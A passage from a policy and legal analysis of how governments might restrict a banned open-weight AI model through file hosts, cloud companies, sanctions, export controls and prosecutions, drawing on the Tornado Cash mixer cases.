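The other difficulty is the number of models. Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to find models that break their rules, and comparing each of 2.9 million models with every banned one would be a large job. Very large models are easier to find. Few files on Hugging Face approach the size of K3, and anyone who wants standard software to run a modified version has to describe its unusual internal structure in an accompanying file. Hugging Face could probably find most versions of K3 with a simple search. An adapter for an image generator would be harder to find because it is one of hundreds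 of thousands of small files that look much alike from outside.

### Companies that run the models

Many users don't download a model but rent access from a company, which can end that access at any time. A blocking order works better against such a company than against a file host, because withdrawing the service cuts off existing users as well as new ones.

So far these companies have done little without outside pressure. Wang and colleagues found that Runware, a service that lets customers generate images without downloading anything, offered 3,928 of the restricted models they had identified. Hugging Face also runs models, on free demonstration pages called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to read the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked users' requests. Seven of the nine leading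 image-editing models undressed a computer-generated woman in response to a single, plainly worded request.

The two researchers then put up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message. Over a week they collected 1,081 requests. About 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in a photograph. The Spaces had no sexual branding, but their users may not be typical of people who edit images on the site. Unlike downloaded adapters, Spaces run on machines that Hugging Face provides, so the company could require filters or shut them down. The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems in June 2026, due to take effect on 2 December. The ban targets the systems' developers and users, which leaves some doubt about what a host has to do.

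Pressure on a website's suppliers has worked before. In 2023 Civitai's image generator ran on servers that a company called OctoML rented from Amazon. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives knew some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After 404 Media published its investigation, both companies tightened their controls, and OctoML soon dropped Civitai as a customer. Civitai found computing power elsewhere and kept operating under stricter rules.

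#### What a cloud company can see

OctoML knew what it was generating because it ran the models itself. A company that only rents out machines knows much less. It has the customer's payment details and can see which chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data they move. It does not normally inspect what the machine is running, and business customers would object if it did. If a customer loads a terabyte and a half onto eight of the newest chips, the company cannot tell from this information whether they are running K3 or a lawful model of similar size.

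A government could require cloud companies to find out more about their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making them verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, but it had not completed the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposed reporting requirement did not cover customers who only run finished models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and many more customers do it, so extending the requirement to them would produce a huge number of reports about ordinary businesses.

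A ban that relied on identity checks and random inspections would still deter companies with something to lose, and it would give the cloud company a reason to act on a tip. A criminal could rent under a false name, as criminals already do for other purposes, or use one of the smaller firms outside the United States that rent out AI chips. But he would need a new account each time he lost one. Like an offshore casino's customer, he would depend on continued access to a service, which someone with the model on his own laptop doesn't need.

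### Which models blocking could restrain

Blocking would have the most effect on K3 and other models too big for an ordinary computer. MacCarthy expects a US ban to work because users must go through a file host or a cloud company, and he is largely right that users of these models need a cloud company. An American order could remove K3 from OpenRouter and the other marketplaces within days.

Americans could still buy access from Moonshot in China. The government could tell internet providers to block Moonshot's website, but this would have the same weaknesses as blocking casino sites. K3's customers are largely programmers, who know how to use a VPN. Organisations with their own data-centre machines, including foreign governments and some large criminal groups, would not need any of these companies once they had the file.

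Blocking is much less effective against small models, and a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 analysis by the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that the models people use to make sexual images of real adults and children are well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold for the "dual-use" models it was considering. These smaller models run on home computers, so only file hosts could restrict them.

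Speed therefore matters much more when banning a small model than a large one. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model that fits on a single data-centre chip, more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. Many of those downloads will be automated repeats, but a government that took a month to ban such a model would be far too late to stop copies from spreading. A government could take a month to ban K3 and still cut off most of its users, because they run it on rented machines.

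## Sanctions and export controls

A site-blocking order binds internet providers and hosts in the country that issues it. American sanctions reach much further, because banks and companies around the world refuse to deal with almost anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. In August 2022 the Treasury added Tornado Cash to that list, the first time it had sanctioned a mixer that runs without an operator. Tornado Cash kept working, but far fewer people used it afterwards.

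### What a designation forbids

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions list, and adding a name to it is called *designation*. Once OFAC designates a company, Americans and anyone in the United States may not do business with it or deal in property in which it has an interest. A bank that holds the company's money must freeze it, which means the company still owns the money but cannot use it.

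The same duty applies to private individuals. *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), a guide by the law firm Orrick, states that an American who received coins directly from Tornado Cash after the designation had to freeze them, report them to OFAC within ten business days and report them again every year. Soon after the designation, a prankster used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Recipients cannot refuse a payment on a blockchain, so Fallon had technically received sanctioned property. OFAC said it would not make such cases a priority.

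Foreign companies obey US sanctions mainly because they need dollars. A bank in Singapore usually makes dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York. If the Singapore bank knowingly does significant business with a designated target, the Treasury can have that account restricted or closed, and few customers are worth that risk. Brownworth and colleagues note that this threat applied to Tornado Cash too. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for moving money through the United States on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. OFAC can also designate foreign companies that help a designated one.

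The threat is much weaker against people who have little to lose in the United States. OFAC designated Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2022. Its average monthly inflows then more than doubled, according to Chainalysis figures in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Many of its customers were probably Russians whom other exchanges had turned away. Garantex kept operating until March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and web addresses.

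### Blender and Sinbad

OFAC designated its first mixer, Blender.io, in May 2022, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Treasury said that Blender, which was custodial, had handled more than $20 million of the money that North Korean hackers stole that March from Ronin, a service that moves coins between blockchains. Blender closed that year, and another mixer, Sinbad, opened within months. OFAC designated Sinbad in November 2023, as police seized its website. American prosecutors later charged three Russians with running both mixers.

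Once a custodial mixer is sanctioned, its customers have an extra reason to leave, because it might disappear with their money. But Blender's case suggests that a designation may shut down a brand without putting its operators out of business. Sinbad's closure is weak evidence of what designation does alone, because police seized its website at the same time.

### How far use of Tornado Cash fell

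On 8 August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, listing its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program since 2019, which is close to the total value that had ever passed through it.

Estimates of how far Tornado Cash's use fell after the sanctions range from about two-thirds to nearly all of it. Chainalysis first compared inflows in the 30 days before and after the designation, and found a 68% drop. Its later estimate, reported in CryptoPotato's *Chainalysis Data Reveals 93% Drop in Tornado Cash Inflows Post-Sanctions*, compared monthly inflows with their average before the sanctions, and found a 93% drop. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), a study from Cambridge Judge Business School, counted transactions on Tornado Cash and on rival privacy tools.

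| Source | What it counted | Periods compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Blockworks | Money paid in | 30 days before and after | 68% |
| Chainalysis, in CryptoPotato | Money paid in per month | After the designation, against the earlier average | 93% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum | January 2020 to August 2022, against the period to December 2023 | 72% |
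| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the main version | The immediate effect | 97% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on all Ethereum privacy tools | The whole period before, against the sanctions period | 48% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Within a month of the designation | More than 90% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Tornado Cash was new in early 2020 and much busier by 2022. Brownworth and colleagues average that whole period, so the quiet early months make the fall look smaller. Comparing with the busy months just before the designation gives a figure above 90%. Chainalysis's 68% is lower, probably because mixer use had peaked in April 2022 and July was already a slow month.

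The 48% figure also counts the tools that people moved to. One of them, Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of stolen coins, grew from 13% of this activity in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Roughly half of the activity therefore left Ethereum's privacy tools altogether, though some may have gone to other blockchains.

Cristodaro and colleagues report more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, while the New York Fed study by Brownworth and colleagues reports 1,184. The lower figure fits Cristodaro and colleagues' own total better. They count about 202,000 deposits on Ethereum from the program's start to June 2025, and at 3,800 a week it would have reached that total in about a year. The higher figure probably describes a busy period. After the sanctions, Brownworth and colleagues found an average of 307 deposits a week.

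#### The money that stayed in the pools

A fall in traffic matters less to a mixer's users if its pools still hold many deposits. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four ether pools held more deposits on average after the designation. The average rose by about 1,540 deposits in the 0.1 ETH pool, 575 in the 1 ETH pool and 163 in the 10 ETH pool, and fell by 43 in the 100 ETH pool.

The "before" average again includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up, which exaggerates these gains. The three smaller pools together gained about 2,360 ETH, while the largest lost about 4,310, so total holdings fell slightly. Still, after an initial rush to withdraw, people began leaving money in the contracts again, and Wu and Bear also found that deposits exceeded withdrawals in the following years.

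Cristodaro and colleagues report the opposite, that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking after that. This is inconsistent with their own table. Deposits minus withdrawals in each pool, multiplied by the pool's size and added up, come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025. The New York and Cambridge accounts are therefore easier to believe on this point.

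Someone who used Tornado Cash in 2023 could still hide among thousands of deposits, especially if they waited before withdrawing. But privacy was worse than before, because few new users were arriving, so anyone who withdrew soon after depositing had little recent traffic to hide in.

### Who stopped serving it

Nobody could control the contracts, but the easy ways of reaching them could be shut off. Tornado Cash's website went offline. Infura and Alchemy, companies that connect many wallets to Ethereum, refused to pass on requests to the contracts, and some exchanges blocked coins that had come from them. Users could still run their own copy of the website, but this took more skill and nerve.

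Use of Tornado Cash also fell by similar percentages on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, even though they have weaker American ties. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the same wallets, with the same compliance filters, serve all three blockchains.

#### GitHub

GitHub went further than the law required. On the day of the designation, it deleted the project's code and suspended several developers' accounts. Two weeks later, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy with legal support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He said he used the code for teaching, and GitHub left the copy up.

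On 13 September OFAC published guidance saying that Americans could copy, discuss and publish the code, as long as they did not use it for a forbidden transaction. GitHub restored the original later that month in read-only form. It had been offline for about six weeks, but copies were available throughout. The Treasury had not asked for the removal, which achieved very little because anyone could copy the code.

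#### Block builders

In principle, the firms that build most of Ethereum's blocks could have stopped Tornado Cash altogether. But most of them included its transactions for the first year, perhaps because nobody knew whether including them was illegal. OFAC had said little about the question, and a lawsuit was challenging the designation.

On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions designation of Tornado Cash. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of Ethereum blocks were excluding Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders in the study, Titan Builder, which had built 10.6% of blocks that year, then produced nearly all the blocks that still included them.

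That was enough. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If one block in 9.4 comes from a willing builder, a transaction waits on average

12 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 113 seconds,

or just under two minutes. The chance that it waits longer than ten minutes, which is 50 blocks, is 0.894⁵⁰, or about 0.4%. Someone who plans to leave money in a pool for weeks will hardly notice. Had Titan refused as well, the wait would have grown, but smaller builders and people who assemble their own blocks would probably still have let some transactions through.

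Shutting the program out completely would have required a majority of the validators who approve blocks to reject every block that contained its transactions. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign of such an effort. The two largest block proposers, who together chose 40% of blocks, accepted these transactions throughout.

Money doesn't seem to explain why anyone kept adding Tornado Cash transactions to blocks. Blocks that contained them earned 15–23% less in priority fees than other blocks, and the researchers conclude from this that the motive was philosophical. That is plausible for some firms, but a builder still earns a fee on each transaction it adds, and other firms may not have bothered to filter.

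Only a few companies had to cooperate to cut off use of Tornado Cash's website, but nearly everyone had to cooperate to cut off use of its contracts. Enforcers face the same problem with file hosts, since one willing host can keep a model available.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022, and the American exchange Coinbase paid for the case. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the donation to him. The users lost in the Texas court but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024. The appeal court's decision, *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), depended on the meaning of the word "property".

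The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury therefore had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person, that the contracts were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them. The judges considered only whether the contracts were property, and decided they were not.

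The judges started from dictionaries of the 1970s, which define property as something that a person can own. An owner can normally use a thing, dispose of it and keep other people away from it. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in an online ceremony that permanently removed the developers' control of the contracts. After that, nobody could alter the contracts, delete them or stop anyone from using them. They pointed out that the sanctions had not even blocked the North Koreans from collecting their money.

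The Treasury replied that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. The court gave three answers.

- Everything on the regulations' list, from bank deposits to copyrights, is something that a person can own, so the general words on the list must mean ownable things too.
- A smart contract of this kind is not a contract in law, because a contract needs two parties and here there is only a user and some code. The Texas court had compared it to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.
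- The code is not a service either, since a service involves human effort. It is a tool that people use to get one.

The Treasury also compared the contracts to patents and copyrights, which bring their owners income. The judges said that nobody owned the unchangeable contracts and that Tornado Cash earned nothing from them.

The ruling protects only code that nobody controls. Tornado Cash also used contracts that people could change, including a register of relayers, and the court said their developers could disconnect these if they chose to comply with sanctions. The court left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could designate. It also acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology outside OFAC's reach and invited Congress to change the law. The precedent binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

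#### Delisting and the mixer rule

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, including the changeable contracts it could have tried to keep there. It then argued that the lawsuit was moot. The Texas court disagreed, and in April it declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, a developer whom OFAC had designated separately, stayed on the list.

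Few users came back. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their summary, but their detailed analysis shows no visible rise on any of the three blockchains. Their data end on 19 June, only three months after the delisting, which is a short time to rebuild a habit or a reputation. Prosecutors were also still pursuing Roman Storm, another of the developers, so using the program may not have felt safe.

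The Treasury also withdrew a reporting rule that its financial-crime office had proposed in October 2023. The rule would have required banks and exchanges to report any transaction they suspected of involving a foreign mixer, along with the customer's name and the addresses used. It would not have banned any transactions, and the work would have fallen to companies that already check their customers. Critics objected that the definition of mixing covered ordinary habits, such as using a new address for each payment. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether reporting alone would have driven users away.

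### Sanctions on an AI laboratory

Unlike Tornado Cash, Moonshot AI has staff, investors, bank accounts, suppliers and paying customers. If OFAC designated Moonshot, Americans could not buy access to Kimi K3 from it or invest in it, and many foreign banks would refuse its payments. Large American companies could not sign the separate agreement with Moonshot that K3's licence requires before they sell access to the model. Smaller sellers might argue that the public licence already gives them permission, but most would probably stop offering K3 anyway, as GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code.

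Designation is the harshest of several measures. Just Security has also published an article in favour of punishing Chinese laboratories over distillation, on the grounds that companies' technical defences have not changed the incentives. The article lists the legal powers the government could use.

| Measure | What it restricts | Direct effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a new executive order | Nearly all American dealings with the company or its property | Uncertain |
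| Commerce Department's Entity List | Sending the company American goods, software or technology | None |
| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Buying or selling the company's shares | None |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Defence Department contracts | None |

The Entity List, which people often confuse with sanctions, restricts what others send to a company. It doesn't stop them from downloading the company's models, because a downloader sends the company nothing. American officials who wanted to put laboratories on the list in 2025 nevertheless expected this to cut off access to the laboratories' models.

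Zhipu AI's case shows that putting a developer on the Entity List does little to restrict its open models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu has since sold shares in Hong Kong and released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models of 2026. It also published an image model that it said was trained entirely on Huawei's chips. Americans, including the Hugging Face staff who investigated July's break-in, kept using its models. The listing may have made chips more expensive for Zhipu and its models weaker, but nobody can observe how good they would have been without it.

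#### What followed the threats of 2026

The administration had a much longer list ready before K3 appeared. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government departments had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

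July's threats against Moonshot had not led to a listing by mid-October either. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions against other targets over stolen AI secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as a start-up founded by Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer, the investment firm MiraclePlus, and three of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google documents to a personal account.

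The sanctions are based on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies accused of brokering stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act lets officials choose from a list of penalties. The October listing of one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), froze the fund's property and banned all transactions with it except imports of goods.

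The same law would be harder to use against Moonshot. Ding took internal documents, whereas a company that distils a model collects answers the developer sells to the public. Doing so breaks the terms of service but may not count as stealing a secret. The government would have a better case if it could show that Moonshot had extracted reasoning Anthropic hides from customers.

The administration also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, a step that one of the bills before Congress would have required. China's commerce ministry objected to both measures on 21 October and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Neither measure restricted what a private American company could download.

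The delay in June suggests why the United States has been slow to sanction the laboratories. Unlike Tornado Cash, Moonshot and DeepSeek have a government that could retaliate for them, and that retaliation would hurt American companies that have nothing to do with AI models.

### Export rules and published weights

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States or passes to foreigners, so they affect American models more than Chinese ones. The Commerce Department's rules have long exempted "published" technology and software, meaning anything the public can get and is free to pass on. A file posted on a public website normally qualifies. Once an American developer publishes a model's weights, the rules no longer cover the file, and Hugging Face can send it to Beijing without a licence.

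In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export control specifically for AI model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of some closed models to most countries. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no open model was then known to have reached. It exempted all published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model when people could download an equally good one for free.

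The rule gave companies an odd incentive to release model weights openly. A company that wanted to put a powerful model's weights in a data centre in India might need a licence, but it needed none to publish the same weights for anyone to download. Officials accepted this because they thought open models brought large benefits and were still less capable than closed ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The older exemption for published technology remained.

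The Commerce Department could narrow that exemption, and has done so before. Since 2020 its rules have covered files for 3D-printing guns, even those already posted online. An American needs a licence to post such a file on a public website. Copies still circulate, but reputable American sites have a reason not to host them. A similar exception for the weights of models above some level of ability would require Meta and Reflection AI to get a licence before release, when the requirement can still keep the weights from spreading, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing a model from Beijing.

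The department has a separate power to restrict imported technology, including software, from countries it considers adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, banning new sales from July and updates from the end of September. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, and Kaspersky closed its American business. The supply-chain rules that officials drafted for Chinese models in 2025 might have had a similar effect on companies that sell access to those models, but a downloaded copy of K3 would have kept working as well as before.

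### Could OFAC block a weight file?

If OFAC designated Moonshot, Americans' copies of K3 might become frozen property. *Van Loon* gives K3 less protection than it gave Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, because Moonshot claims legal rights in K3, publishes it under a licence with conditions, and can charge large businesses that want to sell access. Willett distinguished Tornado Cash from patents and copyrights on the grounds that somebody owns patents and copyrights and can profit from them. As with the contracts, nobody can recall K3 or stop a stranger from running it, but a person can lose control of a thing and still own it, as the owner of a stolen car does.

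One weakness in the argument is that it is unclear whether anyone can hold a copyright in weights. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created, and a model's weights are set by an automatic process. If a court found no copyright, Moonshot would be left with a contract binding only those who accept it, and the file itself would look more like something nobody owns. The licence also matters, because a developer that lets everyone do almost anything with its model, as Zhipu does with GLM-5.2, earns nothing from other people's copies. A version that an anonymous user has modified and given away is even more like the Tornado Cash contracts.

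IEEPA contains another obstacle that the Tornado Cash case did not test. Congress has barred presidents from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, partly because the users' videos it carried fell under this exemption. Hugging Face could argue that model weights are also information, since they are a file of numbers. The government could answer that weights function as a machine and that the exemption was meant for ideas. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights. OFAC's regulations generally limit it to material that already exists. Even a court that protected downloads of K3 might therefore let OFAC forbid Americans to pay Moonshot to make K3's successor.

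Freezing a file would also be awkward in practice. A bank can freeze an account because there is only one and the bank controls it, but K3 exists in an unknown number of identical copies. Each American who had one might have to stop using it and report it within ten business days. Companies with lawyers would delete their copies, but OFAC would have no way of finding the rest, whereas Tornado Cash's public ledger at least let it trace coins.

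OFAC would more likely issue guidance, as it did in September 2022. It allowed Americans to publish Tornado Cash's code while the program was still under sanctions, but prohibited them from running transactions through it. Under the same rule, Hugging Face could keep K3's weights online and would be barred only from doing business with Moonshot. OFAC could adopt a different rule, but it would then have to explain why hosting a designated company's weights is worse than hosting a designated mixer's code.

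## Prosecuting developers

OFAC let Americans keep publishing Tornado Cash's code, but American and Dutch prosecutors charged three of its developers. In 2024 and 2025, courts convicted five people behind three mixers, Bitcoin Fog, Samourai Wallet and Tornado Cash. The operator of Bitcoin Fog held his customers' coins, while the developers of Tornado Cash could not stop withdrawals. Someone who publishes model weights also cannot control what others do with their copies, so the Tornado Cash cases are the closer precedent.

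### Bitcoin Fog

Bitcoin Fog was a custodial mixer. According to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024), Roman Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, helped run it from 2011 to 2021. The government estimated that about $336 million passed through it, including $78 million connected to Silk Road and other darknet markets (L33tz and Baydakova, The Rage).

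American agents arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. He said he had only been a customer. Prosecutors relied on blockchain tracing, which linked him to the payments for registering the mixer's web address ten years earlier. They also had evidence that the service accepted coins regardless of their source. An undercover agent had told the service in a message that his bitcoin came from selling ecstasy, and it mixed the coins without anyone replying.

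In March 2024 a Washington jury convicted the operator of Bitcoin Fog on every count, which covered money laundering and running a money transmitting business without a licence (Department of Justice, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy*). He was sentenced to 150 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*). The appeal court upheld the conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the tracing reliable enough and the connection to Washington sufficient. American law can therefore reach a foreigner who runs a service from abroad, though in this case the authorities could arrest him only after he flew to California.

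### Samourai Wallet

Samourai Wallet was a phone app for holding bitcoin. Its users kept their private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, on their own phones. The app's creators, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, also offered a mixing service called Whirlpool. It grouped five users who wanted to mix the same amount and built a single transaction that paid each of them that amount at a new address. An observer then had a one-in-five chance of matching a payment in with the right payment out. Each phone signed only for its owner's coins, so Samourai could not take them, but every mix needed Samourai's server.

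American prosecutors charged Rodriguez and Hill in April 2024 with conspiring to launder money and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Much of the evidence came from their own words. Rodriguez had called mixing "money laundering for bitcoin" in a private message. Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to someone who asked how to clean dirty coins.

In July 2025 Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty to the money transmitting charge and admitted knowing that some of the money was criminal. Prosecutors put the criminal proceeds at more than $237 million, and the men forfeited about $6.3 million in fees. In November the court sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the maximum for that charge, and Hill to four. President Trump said in December that he would consider pardoning Rodriguez. Because both men pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether arranging a mix without holding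 the coins counts as transmitting money.

### Tornado Cash in two courts

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in the Netherlands, two days after OFAC designated Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. The judges found that the program had concealed about $1.2 billion in ether from 36 hacks.

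Pertsev argued that the contracts ran by themselves and that he had wanted to give people privacy. The judges answered that the contracts did exactly what he and his colleagues had designed them to do, and that the designers had included no serious means of keeping criminals out. Intent was easier to prove than it would have been under American law, because Dutch law counts knowingly accepting a considerable chance that a crime will result as intent. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag so that he could prepare his case.

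American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Semenov was outside their reach, so only Storm stood trial. Storm had been unable to change the pools since 2020, and prosecutors concentrated on what the founders still ran. The founders paid for and updated the front end. In 2022 they also introduced a register that relayers could join only by locking up some of the project's token, TORN. The founders owned a lot of TORN, so they stood to gain if traffic grew.

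In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, which carry up to twenty years each. The Rage reported in April 2026 that prosecutors were preparing to retry those two charges in October. The court has since moved the retrial to April 2027, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla is still considering Storm's motion for acquittal on the charge he was convicted of.

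| Defendant | Control over the mixer | Convicted of | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterlingov | Held customers' coins | Money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting | 12 years 6 months | Conviction upheld, September 2026 |
| Rodriguez and Hill | Ran the server that arranged each mix | Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business | 5 years and 4 years | Pleaded guilty, so no trial |
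| Pertsev | Helped run the front end, not the pools | Habitual money laundering (Netherlands) | 5 years 4 months | Appealed; released with a tag, February 2025 |
| Storm | Helped run the front end, not the pools | Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business | None yet | Acquittal motion pending; retrial on two counts, April 2027 |

### Can software transmit money it never holds?

The American convictions all involve Section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which forbids running an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business can break it in three ways:

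- (A) it lacks a licence that a state requires;
- (B) it has not registered with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN);
- (C) it moves money that the defendant knows comes from a crime or will be used to commit one.

Storm's conviction and the Samourai pleas rest on the third prong of Section 1960. But a defendant can violate any of the prongs only if his business transmits money, which the statute defines as transferring funds for the public "by any and all means".

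Defence lawyers argue that developers cannot transmit money they never held. FinCEN's 2019 guidance supports this argument, since it treats a company that takes in and mixes customers' coins as a transmitter, but not one that only supplies the software. In August 2023 two FinCEN employees told the Samourai prosecutors that the app did not hold customers' coins, which strongly suggested it did not need to register. The defence learned of this only in 2025. However, the employees were giving an informal opinion about registration, and Samourai's developers pleaded guilty to knowingly moving criminal money.

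Prosecutors replied that Section 1960 doesn't mention control. In Storm's case, they wrote that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, although neither controls what it transfers. Judge Failla agreed in September 2024 that the law does not require control, and let the case go to trial.

The frying pan comparison is too broad, because the user's phone and internet provider also transfer the money in that sense. The business the founders built around the contracts was better evidence for the prosecutors. A jury could well decide that people who run the website, set terms for the relayers and hold a token whose value rises with traffic are in the business of moving money. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether this one would have convicted a person who had only written the code.

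Storm's appeal, if he brings one, would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) describes a recent ruling there that swapping bitcoin for cash in person can be money transmitting. The defendant in that case handled the money himself, so the ruling doesn't settle the question of control, but it suggests the court reads the statute broadly.

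#### The Justice Department's policy

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and wallets for what their users did. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) explains that his memo steered them away from licensing and registration offences and towards people who knowingly transmit criminal money. L33tz, in *The DOJ Crypto Memo Is Not A Carte Blanche*, pointed out that these limits did not cover the subsection prosecutors were using against Samourai and Tornado Cash. She was right about those cases. The next month prosecutors dropped the registration part of the charge against Storm but pursued the rest.

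The department went further two weeks after the Storm verdict. *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025) reports that Matthew Galeotti, acting head of the department's criminal division, announced that it would no longer bring Section 1960 charges against developers of decentralised trading platforms. Alston & Bird quote a narrower promise, which covers "new" charges over truly decentralised software that automates transfers between users without taking custody. The promise did not help Storm, and prosecutors could argue that his relayer register kept Tornado Cash from being truly decentralised.

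Galeotti also said that other charges might be appropriate where a developer had criminal intent. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, objected in The Rage that a policy of prosecutorial discretion is not binding. A later attorney general can quickly withdraw it. *DOJ's Blanche Says Scrutiny Is On Crypto Crimes, Not Coders* (Keely, 2026) reports that Blanche, by then acting attorney general, repeated the policy in April 2026 and said developers' lawyers "should feel very comfortable communicating" with his office.

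Michael Lewellen, a developer who had written crowdfunding software that never holds donors' money, asked a federal court in Texas to declare it lawful before he released it. MetaTrader's *Crypto Crackdown Refocused* reports that the court dismissed the case because he faced no credible threat of enforcement. Van Valkenburgh asked why the department had fought the suit if the law was already clear.

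#### Bills in Congress

The shortest proposal is a House bill from February 2026, the *Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act*, sponsored by two Republicans and a Democrat. It would add one condition to Section 1960, that the defendant "exercises control over currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency". Sterlingov would still have been guilty under it. Storm, Rodriguez and Hill would have had a strong defence to the money transmitting charge, though not to money laundering. A Senate bill from January has a similar aim. Baker McKenzie's *The Code Is Not a Crime Moment* (2026) explains that the Senate bill would exempt "non-controlling developers", who write code or maintain infrastructure but cannot carry out a transaction by themselves.

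Republicans put a version of the Senate bill into the CLARITY Act, a law on cryptocurrency markets. The final text would have stopped regulators from treating such developers, and the people who maintain blockchains, as money transmitters. But Ng (2026) reports in *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* that the sponsors removed the references to Section 1960. Developers would not have had to register, but prosecutors could still have brought the charge on which Storm was convicted.

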